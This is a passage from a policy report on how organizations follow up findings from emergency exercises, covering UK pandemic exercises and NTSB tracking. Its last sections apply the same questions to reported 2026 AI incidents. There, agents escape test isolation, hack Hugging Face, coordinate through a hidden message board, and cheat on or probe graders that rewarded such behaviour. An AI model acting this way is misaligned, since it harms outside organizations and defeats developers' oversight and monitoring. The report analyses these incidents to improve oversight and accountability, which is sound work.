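| Delayed release | Faults that the owner can correct within months | The date keeps slipping |

An organizer can combine these forms. For Cygnus, the government could have published the 22 lessons in July 2017 and sent the full report to all 42 forums and to the associations that represent care homes, while keeping the COBR minutes private. Britain has since promised to publish the lessons of its exercises. The organizer should choose the form before the exercise starts, because participants can fairly object if they learn afterward that their words will be public.

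Removing names encourages candor, but it should protect whoever made the mistake, not hide who is responsible for fixing it. The public version can say "A hospital counted beds that had no nurses", as long as the improvement plan still names the office that will write the new bed-count form. In a small exercise, removing names may not hide who was involved. If only one prison took part, people in the prison service will know which one it was.

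Redaction works best when someone other than the author does it, or at least reviews it, and gives a reason for each cut. In the Typhon case, the commissioner did this review, but only after Qureshi had complained and four months had passed.

The organizer of an exercise should send a restricted report to everyone who would have to act on its findings, whether or not they attended. In the case of excess deaths, that would have meant every council. Because the public can't follow up on a restricted finding, an auditor or a legislative committee meeting in private should see it and ask about progress.

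Publishing findings automatically after a set delay would guard against a "pocket veto." Computer-security researchers often tell a manufacturer about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, typically 90 days, whether or not the manufacturer has repaired it. An exercise organizer could do the same with a longer period and require anyone who wants an extension to justify it in writing to a person outside the department.

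Rules for rationing treatment need the opposite timing. NHS England planned to hold its guidance back until a pandemic, when frightened patients would have been most likely to take it as an announcement that hospitals were about to turn them away. The public would have had no chance to object to the rules, and doctors no time to learn them. Publishing in an ordinary year would reduce all these problems, though it would probably bring ministers some bad headlines.

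## Proving that a weakness has been fixed

Once outsiders can read a finding, they can ask whether the weakness has been fixed. The evidence may be the word of the organization responsible for fixing it, an independent check, or a retest that puts the people or systems that failed under the same strain again. Governments mostly rely on the organization's word, which is the cheapest of the three.

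### Three standards of proof

| Standard | Who judges | Typical evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's word | The body that had to make the correction | A revised plan, a training record, minutes of a meeting | The owner reports the activity, not its effect |
| Independent check | An auditor, inspector or outside expert | Documents, interviews, a visit to the store | The thing exists but has never worked under pressure |
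| Retest | Evaluators who watch the performance | Results on the same measure as before | The second test is easier, or everyone knows the date |

In the invented county whose hospitals could not count their free beds at night, the emergency manager can truthfully report that all six hospitals have signed the agreement, but this proves only that they signed. A state inspector might phone the six duty numbers one afternoon and find that one is out of service. A retest would be an unannounced call at 2 a.m. in a bad week for influenza, with someone on the wards to check the bed counts that the hospitals report.

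A single pass can be luck. A hospital that gives a correct answer on 70 percent of nights has a 49 percent chance of passing two tests in a row, but only a 17 percent chance of passing five. A phone call is easy to repeat five times, but a national mobilization is not, so evaluators have to rely on one result more than they should.

The retest also has to be as hard as the original. Proud Spirit was easier than Nifty Nugget, so it left the most important fixes untested. But repeating the same script is no better, because returning players will remember the answers. Organizers should keep the workload the same, such as the number of patients arriving each hour, and change the disease, the place and the date.

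Some corrections need more proof than others. For an updated address list, the owner's word is enough. For a stockpile, someone from outside needs to count the boxes and read the expiry dates. Corrections that depend on tired people from several organizations working together need a retest, and many pandemic findings call for corrections of this kind.

### How a completion rate misleads

Officials often summarize progress as the share of corrective actions completed. In an invented example, a region expects 2,000 patients to need a hospital bed at the peak of an epidemic but has staff for only 1,500 beds. Of the 20 actions in its improvement plan, 15 are revised plans, contact lists and training courses, and the other five would open wards and train the nurses to run them. Completing only the first 15 would make the plan 75% complete, but 500 patients would still go without a bed.

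| What the region does | Actions complete | Completion rate | Patients without a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 of 20 | 0% | 500 |
| Finishes the 15 plans, lists and courses | 15 of 20 | 75% | 500 |
| Then drops two of the ward actions as "no longer applicable" | 15 of 18 | 83% | 500 |
| Instead finishes only the five ward actions | 5 of 20 | 25% | 0 |

The region is no better prepared for the shortage the exercise exposed, even with a 75 percent completion rate. It can even raise that rate by abandoning unfinished work. The region in the last row looks like the worst performer, but it is the only one with a bed for every patient.

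This can happen without any dishonesty, because the actions left at the end are usually the ones that need money or another agency's consent. In a real region the 15 finished actions would probably do some good, since a working contact list might free a few beds by getting patients moved sooner, but the percentage doesn't measure how much. A better progress report would start with the remaining shortage ("500 beds short, as in the exercise") and count the actions that owners have reported complete separately from those that have passed a retest.

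### The Safety Board's labels

The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, has a more informative way of tracking its recommendations. It addresses each one to a named recipient, such as the Federal Aviation Administration or a railroad. The recipient writes back with what it has done or plans to do, and the board, not the recipient, decides on the status. The labels are public, and the main ones are these:

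| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient is on the right track but hasn't finished |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient's plan falls short, and the board is still pressing |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the board asked |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient met the aim in another way |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient did not do it, and the board has stopped pressing |
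| Closed—Reconsidered | The board withdrew the recommendation |

A recommendation can be closed without the weakness being fixed, so it is useful that a reader can see at once whether it was closed because the recipient acted or because the board gave up.

The board cannot compel anyone to act, yet it has long put its acceptance rate at more than 80 percent. That figure covers thousands of recommendations going back to 1967, so a few bad years would hardly change it, and it is a poor guide to how recipients behave now. Like other completion rates, it also gives a recommendation about the wording of a manual as much weight as one for major safety equipment. After a 1969 train collision in Connecticut, for example, the board called for equipment that stops a train automatically when the crew misses a signal. Congress required it only in 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people,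 and railroads finished installing it in 2020.

Exercise programs could copy the labels within a few weeks, but they probably couldn't match the acceptance rate. A crash investigation usually identifies a physical cause and one body that can correct it, whereas many exercise findings require action from several agencies. The board's recommendations also follow deaths, which makes them harder to refuse than advice from a simulated epidemic. Because aircraft fly every day, a correction that doesn't work is likely to show up in later incidents, while a pandemic plan may go decades without a real test. The board also has its own investigators, while most exercise reports come from the organizations that took part.

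### Do exercises improve later performance?

All this assumes that following up on exercises improves the next response. The evidence for that is strongest for small teams. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples with a little over 2,000 people and estimated that well-run debriefs improve performance by 20 to 25 percent. But a small team can try a similar task again soon after a debrief, while a health ministry is unlikely to face another pandemic soon with the same staff.

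Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed the research in *Effectiveness of Hospital Staff Mass-Casualty Incident Training Methods*. Of 243 possible studies, 21 met their criteria. Seventeen were about disaster drills, four were about computer-based and similar training, and none was about tabletop exercises. They concluded that drills help staff learn procedures and reveal problems, but that most of the studies had serious design flaws. The review is old, and finding problems is different from fixing them.

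Real emergencies are a harder test. *The Role of Emergency Preparedness Exercises in the Response to a Mass Casualty Terrorist Incident* (Skryabina et al., 2020) draws on survey responses and interviews from health workers who responded to the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, in which 22 people died. Staff who had taken part in exercises tended to feel better prepared. But this finding relies on their own impressions after the event, and keen staff may be more likely to sign up for exercises.

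A year before the Manchester Arena bombing, the city's emergency services rehearsed their response to a terrorist attack at a shopping center. According to the public inquiry into the bombing, the exercise exposed an overloaded police duty officer and poor communication with the other services. On the night of the bombing, the duty officer was again overloaded, and he did not tell the fire and ambulance services that he had declared an emergency involving a suspected gunman. The attack was close to a retest under real conditions, and it showed that the police's correction had not worked.

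A stronger study would compare organizations that had exercised with similar ones that hadn't. Governments could arrange this without denying anyone an exercise. For example, England has 38 local resilience forums. A lottery could assign 19 to exercise in the spring and the other 19 in the autumn, and an unannounced drill for all 38 in the summer would show how much difference the exercise had made. Because the drill would come only a few months after the spring exercise, it would not measure the slow loss of skill as staff leave.

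### Britain's promises since 2024

Britain has been rebuilding its system for exercises since July 18, 2024, when Hallett published the Covid-19 inquiry's first report. She recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to repeated waves over several years. She also wanted governments to publish the findings of any civil emergency exercise within three months, unless national security prevented it, and to publish an action plan within six months showing who would take each step. These proposals respond to her criticism that governments had let exercises become ends in themselves. They would make findings public and make someone responsible for acting on each one. The three-year cycle would also make retests possible, but organizers would not have to retest what went wrong last time.

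The UK Government (2025) responded on January 16, 2025, two days before the inquiry's six-month deadline. It broadly agreed with the recommendations and promised a large national exercise every year for four years, the first on a pandemic, with a report and recommendations after each. Ministers did not agree to create the independent statutory body, which could have judged whether corrections worked.

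The UK Covid-19 Inquiry follows up its recommendations only by writing to the responsible bodies. Under the procedure in *Internal Monitoring of Inquiry Recommendations*, it asks each body to publish its planned steps and a timetable, and writes again if nothing appears. This shows whether a body has replied, but it doesn't test whether anyone is better prepared. The monitoring also can't last, because the inquiry finished its hearings in March 2026 and expects to publish its final reports in 2027.

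The government therefore assesses its own progress. The Cabinet Office's July 2025 update, *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response*, lists the first recommendation as "closed". Hallett had asked for a single ministerial committee on emergencies, chaired by the prime minister or deputy prime minister, and for ministers to streamline the groups beneath it by July 2026. When the government described its new committee in January 2025, the chair was the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister at the Cabinet Office. That may work well, but the label "closed" doesn't show whether the government did what the inquiry asked or something else. The Safety Board would have had to decide whether this was an "acceptable alternate action" and would have published its decision.

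In November 2025 the government added an online dashboard. According to its user guide, the UK Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025), it opens with the total number of recommendations and the number closed, followed by a bar chart of open and closed recommendations for each part of the inquiry. Anyone can now look up a recommendation's status, which is an improvement on the handling of Cygnus. But the headline figures only count recommendations and closures, and the same kind of count made the invented region look three-quarters ready.

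A count also depends on what officials put on the list. The UK Government built its response to the inquiry's second report, on political decision-making, around the 19 formal recommendations and passed the other findings to policy teams. Some of those findings may matter as much as the 19, but a dashboard of recommendations is unlikely to include them. Similarly, three of the ministers' requests never got onto the plan of the board that followed up Cygnus.

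Deadlines are another weak point. In July 2025 a parliamentary question asked the Cabinet Office for a completion timeline and target dates for unfinished actions. In reply, the minister cited the government's commitment to regular updates, the latest published two weeks earlier (Oppong-Asare, 2025, *Covid-19 Inquiry*).

### Exercise Pegasus

The promised pandemic exercise took place in the autumn of 2025. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) led Exercise Pegasus with the UK Health Security Agency, the successor to Public Health England. In DHSC's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a statement to Parliament, ministers called it the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history. Each of its three core days covered one phase: emergence on September 18, containment on October 9 and mitigation on October 30. A fourth phase, on recovery, was to follow in 2026. The simulated outbreak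 involved a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

Pegasus was much larger than Cygnus and started earlier in the outbreak. About 6,000 professionals took part in each phase, compared with about 950 people in Cygnus in 2016, and 2,000 members of the public contributed through surveys and focus groups. The scenario was also much closer to what happened in 2020, because players had to manage the first weeks of an unfamiliar disease, which Cygnus had skipped, without immediate access to vaccines or treatments.

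Exercise Pegasus was meant partly as a retest. *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* (Marsh, 2025), a paper for NHS England's board, lists eight objectives. The first covers how decisions are made to contain or control a pandemic, including whether priority lessons from earlier exercises and outbreaks "have been embedded". None of the published objectives for the boards set up after Exercise Cygnus had gone that far. If the evaluators took this objective seriously, their results would be the best available evidence on whether weaknesses found in British exercises stay fixed.

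Hospitals were to have a smaller role. NHS England planned to use its incident management structures only partly, and its regional teams would ask hospitals and other providers for no more than a workbook. All 38 of England's local resilience forums were also to take part by workbook, 30 more than took part in Cygnus, but a workbook can only record what people expect to do. Pegasus will therefore probably not show whether hospitals could now handle the demand that overwhelmed them in the 2016 scenario. Sparing them was defensible, since they were about to enter another winter at full capacity.

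Baroness Finn, an opposition member, raised a related problem in a House of Lords debate on January 15, 2026, recorded in Hansard (2026), the official transcript of Parliament. She pointed out that the core days were weeks apart, whereas a real pandemic is "relentless, cumulative and exhausting". The minister, Baroness Anderson, replied that the exercise was partly about getting processes and people in place, and that focus groups had helped make it realistic. Her reply doesn't really address fatigue. Players who return three weeks after a core day have had time to recover, read the guidance and ask a colleague what they should have done.

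Lord Scriven, a vice-president of the Local Government Association, said that after Pegasus, forums were clearer about their roles but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. If he is right, some of the improvement will be lost before anyone measures it.

### What has come out so far

The full report on Pegasus had apparently not been published by early October 2026. Ministers have promised it for this winter, and *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (UK Government, 2026), the web page that accompanies the new national strategy, gives the same date. The exercise's recovery phase was due in the summer, but no account of it seems to have been published either.

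Hallett's three-month limit expired in February 2026, if counted from the end of live play on November 5, 2025. The government can argue that the exercise doesn't end until the recovery phase does, and a report covering all four phases makes sense. But findings from the first three phases have been useful since last autumn to local planners, who need the detail.

DHSC's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, published on March 25, 2026, includes a summary of early findings from Pegasus and a timetable of actions up to 2030. It came out less than five months after live play ended, while the public waited four years for the findings of Cygnus. It also replaces the government's 2011 influenza strategy, which Public Health England had suggested reviewing in its Cygnus report of July 2017.

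| Subject | Cygnus, 2016 | Early findings from Pegasus, 2025 | Next steps and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what | No single document explaining how the response fits together | Decision-making roles need to be clearer, particularly for local bodies | Revise the central document by March 2027; guidance for local responders in 2027–2028 |
| Social care | No agreed way to measure or expand capacity | Infection-control guidance not clear enough for care staff | An action plan for the sector in 2027–2028 |
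| Hospital surge | Rules for triage and surge unfinished | Lessons for surge plans, with no details yet | Revised plans for intensive and specialist care in 2028–2030 |
| Protective equipment | Fit-testing of masks not among the 22 lessons | Gaps in fit-testing; departments need to agree who gets equipment first | Options for fit-testing and a system of priorities in 2027–2028 |
| Emergency law | Legal obstacles identified | Preparatory work on legal powers proved valuable | A draft bill for all types of pandemic by March 2027 |
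| Excess deaths | No area-wide plan in one region; little central advice | Nothing published | No specific action in the strategy |

Several topics recur, but the faults have changed. In 2025 the Cabinet Office wrote the missing concept of operations for central government, but Pegasus then exposed confusion about roles that was worst at the local level, so the repair looks partial. The social care findings are about different faults, one concerning beds and staff and the other guidance on infection. The law is the clearest success. Cygnus led to a draft bill, the Covid-19 response showed that the bill's powers were insufficient, and officials are writing a broader one.

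Hospital surge is the most awkward entry. In 2020 officials recorded the two Cygnus lessons on triage and surge as completed. Six years later, surge plans and thresholds for care are back on the list, with a deadline up to 14 years after the original exercise. This adds to the doubts about the 2020 record, though it doesn't prove that the earlier work was worthless, since hospitals learned a great deal from Covid-19 in between and any surge plan needs regular revision.

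The row on excess deaths may be missing only because another department's plans cover the work. The full report should show whether Pegasus tested it at all.

Many of the strategy's actions would be easy to report as complete without any change in performance. For example, DHSC and NHS England will "explore options" for raising the number of staff whose masks have been checked for fit, and a paper listing the options would fulfill that commitment. A measure such as the share of care workers in a random sample who have a mask that fits would be harder to satisfy with paperwork. DHSC has set a higher standard for distributing protective equipment in England, promising to review and test its plans at least once a year. It also intends to test its planning for vaccines and treatments with independent advisory committees. For most of the other actions, DHSC leads the work and will use existing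 government structures to provide assurance, so the evidence that a weakness has been fixed will mainly be DHSC's own reports.

If the government keeps to Hallett's interval, the next pandemic exercise is due by autumn 2028. By then the guidance for local responders, the action plan for social care and the system for prioritizing protective equipment should all exist, and the organizers could test them under the same strain as in 2025. The hospital surge plans may not be ready, because their deadline is 2030. Unless NHS England brings that work forward, the 2028 exercise could test hospitals on unfinished plans, and a full test of the surge lessons from 2016 might wait until 2031.

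## Following up findings from AI exercises and incidents

An AI developer can repeat a failed test thousands of times in a day, so weaknesses in AI systems ought to be easier to follow up than gaps in pandemic plans. Organizers have published little about AI exercises, but companies have released detailed accounts of several real incidents from 2026, which serve much the same purpose as after-action reports.

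### Exercises on AI

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US computer networks, ran two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024. At the first, in June, government and industry staff worked through how they would share information after a cyber incident involving an AI system, according to CISA. In *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency promised to put the lessons into a playbook, which it released in January 2025. CISA credited the advice of about 150 specialists who had taken part.

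A playbook came out seven months after the first exercise, which is fast compared with Cygnus. But it is advice for companies that choose to share information, and readers can't trace that advice to particular faults. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) is a public after-action report on a general cyber exercise, but there seems to be no such report on the AI exercises, so outsiders can't tell who had to correct what. CISA also lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, which probably made following up harder.

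| Organizer | Exercise | What is public | Owners and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Two tabletop exercises, 2024 | A playbook | CISA wrote the playbook; no sign of a check on whether companies use it |
| Facilitators of Intelligence Rising | A role-playing game about competition over AI, run 43 times by 2024 | A paper on patterns in the games | None |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | About 25 tabletop exercises before April 2025 | The scenario *AI 2027*, which drew on them | None |
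| RAND, a research institute | Games in which players act as senior US officials in an AI crisis | Summaries of insights | Advice for officials in general |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Drills promised in their safety policies of 2023 and 2024 | No results, apparently | Unknown |

The research groups use games to explore how leaders might behave, and their players don't represent the governments and companies they imitate, so unsurprisingly nobody is responsible for acting on the findings. Governments may well have held other exercises in 2025 and 2026, including secret ones. Drills inside the companies would have been the most relevant to the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI's staff had to decide at short notice whether to stop a test.

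### A repair that lasted a day

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself.) OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on August 26. The report's most useful part on follow-up covers the weeks before the break-in.

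In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a server meant to supply them with software, and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led responders to similar activity in a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The server crashed on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they blocked the routes they knew about, removed shared passwords and rebuilt the server.

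On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which may have made the rebuild look successful. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7. Early on July 8, agents reached the internet by another route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems.

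The repair fixed specific vulnerabilities but left the general weakness that supposedly isolated agents shared a server with its own internet connection. NORAD did better in 1980, when it replaced the faulty chip and also changed the messages that had let a single chip failure look like an attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of the failure to the fact that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Another team had seen it about six weeks earlier. Councils in England missed the lessons of Cygnus in a similar way, but in the OpenAI case everyone worked for the same company.

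The way OpenAI classified the problem probably made this worse. In its public incident log, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first treated the break-in as mainly a security issue. Security staff look for holes to close, but working out why the agents kept looking for new ones is a job for alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as their developers intend.

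### What the companies promised in August

Anthropic published its account five days after OpenAI's. In three incidents during hacking tests, Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because an outside testing environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) also covers an incident in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

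| | OpenAI, August 26 | Anthropic, August 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Causes given | Weak isolation; training that had rewarded cheating and probing | Reliance on a single layer of protection; models that explained away signs that their targets were real; recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal |
| Main corrections | Stronger isolation, monitoring of models' reasoning, rules for escalating alerts | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers, repair of faulty training tasks |
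| Owners | Teams and committees | Internal teams, with outside testers responsible for their own environments |
| Deadlines | 30 minutes for handling alerts; none for finishing the corrections | None, though more information was due in the "coming weeks" |
| Outside check at the time | A review of the agents' behavior | A review still at the planning stage |

OpenAI analyzed the causes much better than most public health agencies do in their after-action reports. Its staff reviewed training records and found that models had received rewards for using tools in unintended ways. They also found that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

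That finding suggests an easy correction, checking that each task has a solution. Anthropic now asks outside testers to do this. OpenAI's technical report doesn't seem to list this check among its corrections, although the company promised to train models to cheat less.

OpenAI's plan is weaker on assigning responsibility. The company promised to specify which teams must join the response to an incident and who may pause work, but in August it had not yet done so. It also listed tools it was still developing under the heading "Changes made", so readers have to check each entry to see whether the change exists.

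OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is one of the promised rules, and it would have mattered on June 27, when the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the evaluation rather than a reason to let it continue.

Anthropic had already funded and staffed a large security effort. In early April it began a company-wide program and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their normal work, and most had done so by early summer. By Anthropic's account, the transfer came months before its response to the incidents, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it as part of that response.

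The program's criteria may have been demanding, but they did not cover the systems where the failure happened. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. A letter from Rep. Casar's office notes that the earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

Anthropic also reported that its own staff had undermined one of its corrections. In the spring it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems, and required a new certificate for each repaired task. But in some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in use. Anthropic was tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

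### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study the incident. Three researchers spent six days at the company and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates under review and could remove any nonpublic information. METR could say whether the cuts affected its conclusions, and it stated that, apart from those it noted, they did not.

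METR's review did not cover OpenAI's investigation, its planned corrections, or the earlier incidents in training. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The review is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved in July, but it provides no evidence about whether the corrections would work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted the review's narrow date range. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the warnings OpenAI had missed, most of which came before the period METR studied closely.

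Even within that scope, METR's view of the cause differed somewhat from OpenAI's. OpenAI emphasized agents looking for solutions online. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but thought the scorer would reject them. Hiding the answers more carefully would do little about that motive.

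METR has since argued for broader inquiries, in which independent researchers would assess whether a developer's planned corrections would address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. A comment on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong went further, calling for the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has in crash investigations.

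METR's researchers wrote that they were cautious for a practical reason: while editing, they were aware that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. Unlike the Safety Board, investigators who depend on an invitation will always face that pressure.

### What had happened by November

OpenAI had an unplanned retest in September, when a model in training got online from an environment meant to be closed by using a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, agents had been online for 11 days before OpenAI noticed.

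Isolation had therefore failed again less than a month after OpenAI promised to strengthen it, but detection had improved greatly. Any progress report needs to list the two corrections separately, because a single label such as "partly complete" would hide that one of them had worked.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded July activity with its new monitors running. In the replay, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than the September alert, because staff had improved the monitoring using what they learned from July. The Spanish-language site Diario TI notes that no independent party has published a validation of the replay, and that OpenAI's monitors for misbehavior were not running on the July evaluations.

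| August promise | Evidence by November 2026 | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict internet access from research computers | A model got online in September; OpenAI then paused some training and strengthened containment | Strong evidence that the first version failed |
| Monitor models' reasoning and actions | A replay, and a real alert within 15 minutes | Fairly strong for this kind of escape |
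| Test security continually with AI models | OpenAI reports that it does so | The owner's word |
| Settle who may stop work in an incident | A person reviewed the September alert within minutes, and OpenAI paused training | Suggestive, since the written rules may still be changing |

OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

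An outside check of the corrections may already have begun. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's safeguards for three weeks and found weaknesses, but it gives few details, and the claim needs a better source. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes plans for METR to assess monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run and for three other organizations to examine other safeguards. Reports were still to come.

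In its later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. It has added new ones, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no legitimate solution. The task puts a model under much the same pressure as in the real incidents, which makes it a proper retest, although Anthropic still writes and grades the test itself.

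These repairs cost money that a competitor might choose not to spend. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for safety monitoring during development at 20 percent. In August, OpenAI also paused one kind of training on the models it planned to release next for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold. But neither company had to wait for a legislature. The people who decided the repairs mattered could pay for them within weeks, while those in charge of Crimson Contagion could not.

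### Findings that belong to several companies

For some shared findings, one organization is clearly responsible for the fix. OpenAI reported the flaws in its message server's software to the supplier, JFrog, which could correct them for all its customers. ITPro has reported that misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic came from one outside testing firm, Irregular. If so, a correction at that firm would protect several developers, provided they don't each demand different rules. Anthropic's new rules apply only to tests of its own models.

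Other findings have no such owner. Every large developer trains models by rewarding success, and any of them could accidentally reward cheating. Each company would have to make its own corrections, using methods it may regard as trade secrets.

Publicity already spreads some findings between rival AI developers. Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement in the Hugging Face break-in, and found incidents that Anthropic's monitoring had missed for months. No organization in the pandemic record responded that quickly to another's lesson. But the search depended on OpenAI's willingness to publish, and nobody had a duty to check that other developers searched too.

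The European Commission has the strongest powers to impose such a duty. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models by demanding documents, evaluating models, requiring corrective measures and fining companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to comply. But the law mainly covers models on the European market, and the model behind most of the July activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

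American states have narrower powers. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report certain serious incidents to its emergency services office, generally within 15 days. From 2027, the office must also publish an anonymized yearly summary, which could reveal patterns across companies. No one identified such patterns across the biological exercises GAO audited. But California doesn't require an independent audit of the corrections, and its definition of an incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that harms only computers may not qualify. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting.

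Federal oversight is mostly voluntary. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising internal controls and outside auditors. ITPro reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors, so it has had some effect, but no court can enforce it. The United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents that month. Such a channel is much better suited to urgent warnings than to follow-up, since neither country is likely to let the other inspect its laboratories.

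CISA's playbook, the product of the 2024 exercises, gives companies another place to report. In its account of the July response, OpenAI described contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog, the other affected companies and its advisers, but none with CISA. OpenAI and CISA may have talked privately, but nothing in the public record suggests that the playbook played a part in the incident.

A workable division of responsibility would leave each correction to the company that can make it. The European Commission or a new American body could keep the shared list and set deadlines, and investigators with a legal right of access could check the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, could spread technical fixes quickly, but its members would be judging one another.

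Legal risk complicates follow-up because companies that expect a lawsuit have a reason to write less down. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Aviation partly solves this problem. US law bars the use of the Safety Board's reports in civil suits for damages, but courts can still consider the underlying facts. Lawmakers could copy that rule for AI incidents and still keep the power to punish companies that hide them.

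### How far the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war holds

In an AI emergency, the government would face problems similar to those in the Crimson Contagion report. Several departments would have a claim to lead, and companies would hold most of the information. Running software could not settle how to divide authority, so exercises on that question will be as slow and expensive to repeat as pandemic exercises.

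Technical repairs are different because their owners can test them thousands of times to look for rare failures, while no health ministry can rehearse a pandemic that often. Suppose an agent escapes in one run out of 1,000. A test of 100 runs has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, while a test of 3,000 runs has only a 5 percent chance. Rare failures matter because developers run so many agents. METR reports that the July evaluations launched tens of thousands of them, and 20,000 runs at that rate would produce about 20 escapes.

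A test that is easy to run can still mislead, because an agent may behave differently when it has evidence that it is being tested. If developers try to fix cheating by penalizing a model each time a monitor detects it, they may train the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Anthropic altered its monitor for use in training to reduce that risk. Military planners face a similar problem because an enemy can adapt to their plans, whereas a new influenza strain cannot learn a hospital's plan and adapt to it.

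Fixes to AI safeguards also become outdated faster. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and the company warns that some models reveal less of their reasoning than others. Isolation that contains this year's model may fail against one that is better at finding software flaws. A mortuary built after Cygnus would still have been there in 2020, but a model developer should not assume that a fix will still work on the next generation of models.

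Some findings stop applying for good reasons. OpenAI removed the message server from the affected research environment, so the faults in its passwords no longer need fixing there. The record should give that reason instead of just "closed".

Safeguards can also be missing without any change of model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on conversations involving contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A simple automated probe that sent a forbidden test question through every route each day would probably have found the gap in the first week. Retesting is easy, but it only helps if someone decides to do it and covers every route.

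### An improvement plan for one invented finding

In this invented example, an AI laboratory runs a functional exercise at 11 p.m. on a Saturday. The organizers plant evidence that an agent in a hacking test has reached the internet. The test runs on an outside firm's computers.

The first draft of the after-action report reads, "Escalation of agent incidents should be strengthened." The evaluators reconstruct the night's events and replace that sentence with the following plan.

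| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The alert came after 4 minutes, but the test kept running for 5 hours and 20 minutes. |
| Causes | The on-call engineer thought she needed permission from the head of evaluations, who was on a flight. The testing firm took instructions only from a contract manager who works office hours. A mistaken stop would have wasted about $50,000 of computing. |
| Corrective actions | (1) Give the on-call engineer written authority to stop any test. (2) Build one stop command that works on both companies' computers. (3) Change the contract so that the firm must obey it at any hour. |
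| Owners | The laboratory's chief security officer for the first two; the testing firm's operations director for the third. The laboratory's chief executive rules on any dispute within 14 days. |
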